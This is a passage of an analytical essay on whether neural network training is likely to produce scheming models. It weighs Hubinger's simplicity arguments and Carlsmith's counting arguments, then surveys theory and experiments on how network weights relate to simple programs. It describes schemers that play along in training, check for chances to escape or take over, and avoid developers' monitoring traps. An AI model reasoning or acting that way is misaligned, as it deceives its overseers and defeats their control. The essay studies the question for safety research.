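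Belrose thought the most natural reading was a count of functions, or more exactly of groups of functions that correspond to goals. She considered the versions that count programs or parameters much weaker, so in her view the essay had attacked the strongest version of the argument. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said he had told Turner and Pope that Hubinger wasn't counting functions. His evidence was that people who make these arguments talk about "bits" and about complexity relative to a world model. But he also found the written versions vague, and he didn't think any counting argument was solid.

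The talk gives each side some support. It defines simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, which fits Greenblatt's reading. But when someone asked Hubinger at the end what he meant by "model space", he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs.

Turner eventually asked whether Hubinger had made a simplicity argument with no counting in it. If we count programs, the coding theorem largely removes the distinction between counting arguments and simplicity arguments. The distinction remains if we count functions, since each function counts once however complex it is. If we count parameter settings, it depends on how many settings produce each behaviour. Both Hubinger and Turner said that nobody yet understands this well enough to make the argument.

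### The hazy argument and the restaurants

The hazy argument doesn't assume that training follows a count of programs or of anything else, so the four steps don't apply to it. Carlsmith supports it with an analogy about a man called Bob, whose tastes we don't know. In the version in his reply to Belrose and Pope, Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should give a "hefty" probability to Bob having eaten at a Chinese restaurant, even though we have no reason to think he chose at random.

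That probability depends on how we express our ignorance. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, 33% if every cuisine is, and 62% if we give both views equal weight. Any of these might count as hefty, which is why the analogy seems persuasive.

Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument would also have predicted overfitting, and that we now have a great deal of evidence against this. Carlsmith answers that it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before that evidence came in. Suppose a town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week because he likes golf. This tells us little about where he eats. To apply the lesson from overfitting to scheming, we would have to name a feature that training favours and that schemers lack. Similar behaviour on training data and new data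 isn't such a feature, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Carlsmith thinks simplicity is a good candidate, but then we have to ask whether schemers are simple.

Carlsmith is right that the failure of one such argument doesn't refute the other. But the number of restaurants is more informative than the number of possible goals. A town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many residents who like Chinese food, and Bob may well be one of them. Nothing similar connects the number of possible goals to what training favours. Restaurants are also easier to count. Opening a second dining room doesn't make a restaurant twice as likely to attract Bob, but it's unclear whether wanting paperclips and wanting blue paperclips are one goal or two.

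The same problem affects the division into kinds. If the four kinds of model are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 25%. It rises to 50% if we distinguish only schemers from everything else, and to nearly 100% if every goal is equally likely. Dividing the non-schemers more finely could bring it well below 25%. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the right answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. He also says, fairly, that Belrose and Pope haven't explained how to reason instead. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it is hard not to spread our suspicion over all of them.

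The number of restaurants matters in one way even if Bob doesn't choose at random. As Carlsmith notes, more restaurants means more variation in quality, so if Bob looks for the best meal in town, the most common cuisine has more chances to provide it. Similarly, if schemers can have a great many different goals, the simplest of those goals may be very simple. The number of goals then matters to the hazy argument, but only by turning it into a simplicity argument. Without that, the hazy argument is a reason not to dismiss scheming before looking at how training works. Carlsmith describes it as mainly a move towards agnosticism about what training selects for.

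### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

In his talk, as in his later model of goals, Hubinger compares models that differ only in their objectives. A Christ must contain a full specification of what the developers want, and a Luther needs a description precise enough to identify it correctly in every situation. A Pascal, the deceptive model, needs only the simplest long-term goal. As the developers' objective becomes more complex, so do the Christ and the Luther, while the Pascal stays about as complex as before. So for a sufficiently complex objective, the Pascal should be the simplest of the three. This part of the talk assumes that training finds much the same simple solution whatever path it takes, which Hubinger thought slightly more likely than not. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he added that the absence of overfitting makes him more worried, because he thinks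 deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he argues that this saves only a tiny fraction of a model's capacity. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 or more concepts as complex as honesty, he estimates, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

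Even this is too much, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest model. The comparison therefore depends on the extra information needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2^50 concepts, each of which could serve as a goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so if each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the simplest possible label saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

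Hubinger would probably dispute that one label is enough. He compares a model that points to the developers' wishes to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a human. "What the training process rewards" could likewise refer to the values in certain transistors, the instructions of a particular person or what the developers really want, and a model that picks the wrong one will lose reward. A schemer avoids this difficulty because it works out what will earn reward while it is running, so the result doesn't have to be stored in its parameters.

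But another model could use the same reasoning. Suppose a schemer does well in training, and we add an instruction to its program to treat whatever it works out about reward as its goal, in place of its long-term goal. The new program doesn't scheme and is longer only by that instruction. If the instruction takes 200 bits, the simplest schemer can be at most 200 bits simpler than the simplest alternative. The limit would be looser if the conclusion about reward had no identifiable place in the program. Adding a simple long-term goal and an instruction to pursue it could similarly turn a reward seeker into a schemer. The two complexities may therefore be close enough that the choice of universal machine and the errors in the four steps could decide which is smaller.

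A small difference in bits can be a large difference in probability. Fifty parameters out of a trillion are negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees capacity for other uses, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. But if training followed algorithmic probability, being 50 bits simpler would make an outcome about 10^15 times as likely. So we can't conclude from his estimate that a simpler goal makes little difference under the first of the four steps without knowing how strongly training favours each bit of simplicity.

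The argument from simple goals also has an implication that Carlsmith finds implausible. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, a schemer should end up with something like the simplest possible long-term goal. His example is a model that wants to "maximize hydrogen" even though it never dealt with hydrogen in training. Most accounts of scheming imagine goals related to the training task, such as getting gold over the very long term. Concepts prominent in training might be easier to turn into goals, but this would also help the alternatives to scheming, because the developers' objective and the reward are especially prominent. Strong selection for simplicity could also undermine the motive for scheming, because a model can't protect its goal by playing along if it expects training to replace that goal with a simpler one however well it performs.

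Program counting makes the simplest goal the most probable single goal, up to a constant factor, but it doesn't give that goal most of the total probability. In the model with 40 shared bits and 30 free ones, each of the billion deceptive objectives could have a similar probability.

### The cost of deceptive reasoning

Schemers have simpler goals, but they are at a disadvantage because they must do reasoning that other models can skip. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. First, a schemer has to conclude that playing along will serve its goal. Second, it has to keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over, while developers may be setting traps for it. Third, if it does anything to undermine its developers in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. A schemer can skip the third kind by not undermining them, but it is then less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the first kind may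 be easy, while the second could take considerable effort under close monitoring.

Carlsmith makes a rough comparison for a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the decision to play along takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go towards getting reward. Even with his first, more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the parameters. He thinks it would be strange if this saving outweighed the extra computation. He warns that the comparison may not apply to models that can do this reasoning in parallel with other work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it again for each input.

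The two percentages measure different resources, so the comparison depends on how we convert one into the other. Under the speed prior S_Kt, for example, a 0.1% increase in running time adds a penalty of only about 0.0014 bits, which a goal one bit simpler would more than offset. A schemer would have to run 2^50 times as long to lose a 50-bit advantage. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't take longer over an answer, so steps used for scheming displace steps that would have improved its performance. The penalty then depends on how much the model needs those steps, which the speed prior doesn't measure.

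Hubinger accepts that schemers do worse on speed, and says that the size of a network is traditionally a hard limit on computation. In the later discussion with Belrose and Pope, he argued that larger networks relax this limit, making simplicity relatively more important. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his talk, deliberately biasing training towards less computation is unlikely to be viable because the resulting models wouldn't be competitive. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because if extra reasoning already hurts schemers much more than a simple goal helps them, training only needs to favor speed to some extent.

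Carlsmith also makes a more speculative argument. Suppose two equally capable people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get paid and can spend the money on paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, who has developed tastes and habits suited to the work. Models that care about the task itself might have a similar advantage over schemers, but he gives this little weight. He also thinks all these differences could be too small to affect training, in which case factors such as when the developers stop training might matter more.

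### Objections to the comparison itself

Belrose and Pope doubt that goals are the right thing to compare. Hubinger's calculation treats a model's goal as a separate component that could be replaced while everything else stayed the same. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a component, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. Even if a model contained an explicit objective, that objective might not describe what the model does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model generates several possible operation plans and the system picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given a huge number of plans to choose from, the system would find ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than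 plot to blackmail the hospital.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, a person buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York and has worked out that the ticket will get her there. He thinks that future AI systems pursuing goals as strategically as people do is enough to raise the question of scheming. His estimates assume that the models are goal-directed, and he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if they were only weakly goal-directed.

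The objection affects Hubinger's calculation more than it affects the four steps. If goals aren't separate components, we can't estimate which model is simpler by comparing goals alone, but the coding theorem still applies to each model's behaviour as a whole. Carlsmith raises the related problem that a schemer's extra reasoning might need its own parameters, which would add to the schemer's complexity as well as its running time.

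Belrose and Pope also think that what we know about training counts against schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1%. In his reply, Carlsmith didn't examine this evidence in detail, but called it a more interesting line of inquiry than the philosophy of counting. He agreed that good evidence of a bias against schemers could quickly outweigh any counting argument, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food would outweigh the number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he eats.

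## From programs to the weights of a trained network

The first of the four steps assumes that training produces behaviours roughly in proportion to their algorithmic probability. But gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and layout the developers fixed in advance; it doesn't choose among programs. Results about programs therefore apply only if weights behave enough like programs.

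### Algorithms of a fixed size

In her exchange with Hubinger, Belrose argued that the universal prior, the speed prior and priors over circuits don't apply to deep learning. Her reason was that deep learning searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, not over Turing machines or circuits of varying lengths. Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose didn't see how, and asked for a version of Solomonoff's prior in which all programs have the same length.

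Hubinger is right about size. The fixed-length count gives every n-bit string the same weight, and simple outputs still keep their exponential advantage as long as the machine is allowed to leave some bits unread.

Belrose also mentioned running time and structure. Programs can still be padded under a time limit, so a short, fast program still has many copies, although the proof that many programs imply a short one becomes weaker. Structure is a harder problem. We can regard a network's layout as a machine and its weights as the program, but the count is for universal machines that can skip unused bits. An ordinary network can't run arbitrary programs, and it uses all its weights every time. Hubinger said that the theory captures some important facts about how networks generalise and is badly wrong about others, and that he was more optimistic about settling the question of deception by experiment.

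### Weight settings as programs

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss a proposed connection between programs and weights. On a universal machine, if an output needs only a few specific bits, the rest of the program can take any value. Similarly, if a behaviour needs only a few weights to be set precisely, the other weights can vary, so the behaviour fills more of the space of possible settings. A learner that starts from a uniform distribution over weights would then favour simple behaviours before seeing any data.

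Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, so that each setting of the weights is a string of 8,000 bits. One behaviour needs exact values for 50 weights and works with any values for the other 950. It fixes 400 bits, so a share of 2^(-400) of all settings produce it. A second behaviour needs exact values for 60 weights, which reduces the share to 2^(-480), so the first has 2^80 times as many settings. The share also depends on how precisely each weight must be set. If the second behaviour needs only the first three bits of each of its 60 weights, it fixes 180 bits and has 2^220 times as many settings as the first.

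The argument that Dingle and colleagues used for input-output maps also applies to any network with finitely many weight settings and inputs. A behaviour that fills a share 2^(-k) of the weight space can be specified by a program of about k bits plus a description of the network's layout, so a behaviour that fills much of the space must be simple.

A behaviour with a short program can still fill little or none of the weight space, just as some simple shapes are rare in RNA folding. For example, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, although a very short program can. Hubinger infers from the simplicity of a schemer's goal that training is likely to produce a schemer. This inference holds only if behaviours with short programs fill a large share of the weight space.

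### Bushnaq's error bounds

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) describes learning over programs and learning over weights in the same form. (SLT is singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory.) In both cases, an unknown program generates a label, 0 or 1, for each input in a series. The learner assigns a probability to each label before seeing it and then updates by Bayes' rule. Its error on a label is -log2 of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit.

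The learner over programs starts by giving every string of T bits the same probability, 2^(-T). For each input, a universal machine runs the string with the input on its work tape, and the learner reads the output as a probability. To make this computable, Bushnaq stops the machine after t steps, or earlier if it needs more than s cells of work tape. For any program q that runs within these limits,

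total expected error ≤ C(q) + error of q,

where C(q) is the length of the shortest equivalent program on the limited machine. If C(q) is 1,000, the learner does at most 1,000 bits worse than q in total, however many labels it has to predict. This is because q and its padded copies make up at least a share 2^(-C(q)) of all the strings, so the learner gives any series of labels at least that fraction of the probability that q gives it. Moving to another machine adds the length of a simulator to the bound, provided the new machine has a constant factor more space and enough time for about t log t steps.

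The learner over weights starts from a uniform distribution over a cube, in which each weight lies between -L/2 and L/2. Take any setting w, and let v be the share of the cube in which the network's log-probabilities differ from those of w by at most ε bits on every possible input. After N labels,

total expected error ≤ -log2 v + N·ε + error of w.

The tolerance ε is necessary because the weights are real numbers, and specifying a setting exactly could take infinitely many bits. If v is 2^(-400) for an ε of 0.001, and there are 100,000 labels, the learner does at most 400 + 100 = 500 bits worse than w, or 0.005 bits per label. The proof assumes a uniform distribution for simplicity, but Bushnaq says it works the same way for other distributions, such as a Gaussian.

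Neither bound assumes that later inputs resemble earlier ones. This matters for scheming because a schemer might wait for conditions that never occurred in training. However, the bounds limit only the total error, so all 500 bits of error could fall on the first inputs after deployment. The bounds also assume that the learner keeps receiving correct labels.

The bound for networks also doesn't establish the link between programs and weights in either direction. Its proof never encodes a program in the weights. The term -log2 v measures only volume, even though it looks like a description length, so the bound doesn't show whether behaviours with short programs fill a large volume.

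### The missing link

Bushnaq states the missing steps as two conjectures. The first is that a learner over programs predicts nearly as well as any weight setting w, with an extra error of -log2 v plus the length of a description of the architecture plus some terms for limited precision. The second is that a learner over weights predicts nearly as well as any program q, with an extra error of C(q) plus the number of bits needed to set up a simulated machine in the weights plus a term for precision. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing programming languages.

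He thinks something like the first conjecture is true but expects the second to be false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a bounded universal machine, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. He tried to prove it for these but didn't succeed.

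A comment on *From SLT to AIT* explains why unused weights are not completely free, unlike unread bits on a tape, which can take any value. Suppose a network stores each bit of a program in a separate neuron. If the program is short, some neurons have nothing to store, and a strongly negative bias can keep them from ever firing. Their other weights can then take many values, but not all, because large enough weights would overcome the bias.

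Suppose that storing a program bit fixes 20 bits of the weights, while silencing an unused neuron fixes 5. Each extra program bit then fixes 15 more bits of the weights instead of one. A 100-bit program therefore has 2^300 times as many settings of this kind as a 120-bit program, instead of 2^20 times as many. But these settings give only lower bounds on the two behaviours' shares of weight space. The network may compute either behaviour in many other ways, so the construction doesn't show which one fills more of the space.

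#### From models to programs

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove something close to the first conjecture without a time limit. They construct a machine that imitates a model with continuous parameters, provided the model gives every possible output at least some minimum probability. The machine chooses a region of the parameter space at random, generates an output using the parameters at the region's centre, and narrows the region as it generates more outputs. In their example with two parameters, the parameter space is a square. The region is the whole square for the first output, a quarter of it for the second, and a sixty-fourth for the third and fourth.

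The regions shrink fast enough to keep the error in the natural logarithm of the probability below 1/t² at step t. These errors sum to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, so the probability the machine gives any sequence, however long, is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's. A universal machine can simulate this one, so Solomonoff's distribution gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the model's probability.

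The result also shows how free parameters affect the bound on the sequence's code length. For typical data, the bound is the code length under the model's best parameters plus an excess that grows by about λ bits each time the amount of data doubles, where λ is the model's learning coefficient. In a regular model with 100 parameters, λ is 50, but it can be much smaller in a model where many changes to the parameters leave the predictions unchanged. Because this is only an upper bound, it shows that data a network predicts well have short codes, but it doesn't show that short programs occupy much of the network's weight space.

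#### Small weights instead of many settings

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies a transformer that can run any program because it applies the same block repeatedly and has a growing memory. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step. For a function of complexity K, the smallest weight norm, measured in these steps, approaches K/log2 K as K grows. A function of complexity one million bits would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of one step each. Each of these weights carries about 20 bits, mainly through its position in the network.

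Weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero during training, would therefore favour short programs if training found the best possible solution. But the theorem concerns the smallest-norm weights that compute each function, not how many settings of the weights compute it. Musat's results on random weights are mostly negative. If we draw the weights independently and let the network grow, either the chance of a small norm goes to zero or almost no network ever produces any output. It is still unknown whether weight distributions of the first kind, where small norms become rare, could produce a reasonable distribution over programs.

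*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes narrow networks as closely related to short programs but "not quite the same". It calls for research into how far successful architectures have a nearly universal bias before they receive any data.

#### Circuits

A network that processes its input once is more like a circuit than a program. A short program may run for a long time, so a function can have a short program without having a small circuit. A reply to the discussion of Bushnaq's slides, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, divides the problem into two parts. The first is to show that choosing uniformly among all circuits up to some size favours small circuits in the right way, and the second is to show that choosing network weights at random amounts to choosing circuits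 uniformly.

According to the reply, the first part may be true only up to a certain size limit. A simple padding argument works for programs, but circuits are harder to handle. Specifying the two inputs of a gate takes about 20 bits in a circuit of 1,000 gates and about 40 in a circuit of a million. But the larger circuit also has more positions for the gates that a function needs. The advantage of a small circuit may therefore depend on the size limit, whereas the advantage of a short program hardly depends on the length at which we count programs.

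### Functions computed by random networks

For small functions, one can measure each function's share by drawing a network's weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes. Seven inputs that are each 0 or 1 have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 · 10^38, functions that assign a 0 or 1 to each combination. If all of these functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never turn up twice.

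A perceptron without a bias term outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If each of its seven weights is equally likely to be positive or negative, all of them are negative with probability 2^(-7), and the output is then 0 for every input. This function would have a probability of only 2^(-128) if all output tables were equally likely. Louis (2025) reports in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that he and his colleagues proved a more general result, that every possible number of 1s in the perceptron's output table is equally likely. Only one table has no 1s, while an enormous number have about 64, so functions with very uneven tables, which are simple, tend to be much more probable individually.

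Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Louis and others have studied this bias in a series of papers since 2019. In small networks with several layers, they found by sampling that a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis that incorporates the group's *Nature Communications* paper on the subject, describes the prior on such functions by the bound

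P(f) ≲ 2^(-a·K(f)).

The experiments use Lempel-Ziv compression to estimate K(f). The slope a depends on how widely the initial weights vary. The slope is 1 in what Mingard calls the ordered regime and less than 1 in the chaotic regime, where networks generalise poorly.

The value of a matters because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If probabilities are close to the bound and a is 1, the functions at each level of complexity have about the same total probability. If a is 0.8, the functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together 2^20 times as probable as the simplest ones, so complex functions dominate. Louis notes that chaotic regimes occur with some activation functions, such as tanh, but not with the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The simplicity bias therefore depends on the network and its initial weights.

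Mingard also finds that the priors follow Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank by probability. A simplicity prior roughly follows the same law, since about 2^K functions are at least as simple as one of complexity K, which gives that function a rank of about 2^K. But Zipf's law doesn't determine which functions rank first, so a prior that favors complicated functions could also follow it.

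#### Short programs and short formulas

The thesis includes a network simple enough to prove results about. Its architectures correspond one to one with logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are ORs of ANDs, such as "(A and not B) or C". The length of the shortest such formula for a function determines the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it, and random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias and improves generalisation.

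This proves that simple functions get more weight, where "simple" means having a short formula in disjunctive normal form. Parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, can be computed by a short program that counts the inputs that are on and checks the last binary digit. But a formula in disjunctive normal form has to list every odd combination separately. With seven inputs, that takes 64 groups of seven variables, which is as long as such a formula ever has to be. Parity is therefore among the most complex functions for the network, even though it is among the simplest in terms of programs.

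Sterkenburg objects more generally to treating the measured prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He grants that coding theory may help to analyse the measured prior, but finds the suggestion that it approximates "the" universal simplicity prior neither very useful nor clearly meaningful. Even without that suggestion, the measurements show that some networks favour functions that compress well, which is enough to explain why those networks don't memorise simple data. Extending this explanation to schemers would require the claim that the measured prior approximates the universal one, because nobody has measured how compressible a schemer's behaviour is.

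#### Probabilities on image data

For image classifiers, random sampling would essentially never produce a network that fits the training data, so Louis and his colleagues estimated the probability of a fit from a mathematical approximation for very wide networks. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network gives all m training labels correctly. It is the total weight of the class of functions that fit the data. A known theorem then limits the error rate of a Bayesian learner on new data to approximately

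(-ln P(S) + ln(1/δ)) / m,

with a probability of at least 1 - δ. If there are 10,000 labels and P(S) is e^(-500), the bound is about 5% at 99% confidence. For random labels with two classes, P(S) is on average 2^(-10,000), and the bound rises to 69%, which is worse than guessing.

Louis reports that the bound predicted the errors of trained networks fairly well on three standard image datasets, and that it rose as expected when the researchers randomised some of the labels. This was somewhat surprising, because the theorem applies to Bayesian learners and the networks had learned by gradient descent.

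### Gradient descent and volume

Louis separates two hypotheses. The first is that random weights favour simple functions. The second is that this bias explains most of what trained networks learn, with the training method making only a small difference. The second hypothesis would explain why the bound worked. It also fits the finding that infinitely wide Bayesian networks generalise about as well as ordinary trained ones. Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, changes accuracy by up to about 5%, and adjusting the learning rate can remove even this difference.

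In 2021, Mingard, Louis and colleagues tested the second hypothesis in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. They trained networks repeatedly and compared how often the networks reached each function with that function's Bayesian probability. Mingard's thesis qualifies the answer in the paper's title. Training approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that their hidden layers develop new representations of the data.

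Vaintrob made a stronger objection in the discussion of Bushnaq's slides. Gradient descent moves in small steps from its current setting instead of comparing all the settings that fit the data, so it can reach a solution only if a path of improvements leads there. His example is again parity, but of an unknown subset of the inputs. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 possible subsets, and linear algebra can usually find the right one from little more than 100 examples. But any wrong subset, even one that differs by a single input, gives the right answer on exactly half of all possible combinations of input values. Getting closer to the right subset therefore doesn't improve the score, and gradient descent has almost no information about which way to move. Bushnaq agreed that this matters a great deal and called his slides a simplified first version.

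Even a proof that simple schemers fill most of the weight space wouldn't show that training produces them. The series of improvements made during training could produce a model that cares about the task long before it produces one that reasons about its own training, or the reverse.

The reply on open problems also questions the Bayesian side of the comparison, because it isn't clear that Bayesian networks generalise well. The success of gradient descent is little evidence that they do, since it is such a different process. Practical approximations of Bayesian learning may not help either, because on a large network they might just move to a nearby solution and stay there, as gradient descent does. A rough calculation in the reply, presented with a warning that it could be wrong, suggests that infinitely wide Bayesian networks learn functions of on/off inputs much as one fits a polynomial,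 and generalise rather poorly. If it is right, the similarity that Louis reports may not extend to tasks that require intermediate steps, because such networks don't learn those steps.

### From small functions to goals

A function of seven on/off inputs has a table of 128 bits, which a compression program can process instantly. The language model in the earlier example has 10^5,000 inputs of full length, so nobody can compress its table or estimate its share of the weight space by sampling. The comparison between a schemer and another model is also much finer than those in the experiments. The previous section gave reasons to think that the two might differ by 200 bits or fewer, while each may take billions of bits to describe. An exponential trend across simple and complex functions is little help in comparing two almost equally complex behaviours, especially since many simple outputs fall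 far below the trend.

Random initial weights may also be the wrong starting point. If a model first learns to predict text and acquires its goals in later training, that later training starts from weights that already contain much knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest treating the earlier data, or the weights themselves, as information that programs may use. The relevant complexity is then the length of the shortest program that produces the new behaviour from the old weights. This would shorten the descriptions of both a schemer's goal and the developers' objective, but we can't learn from experiments with random weights which description would shorten more.
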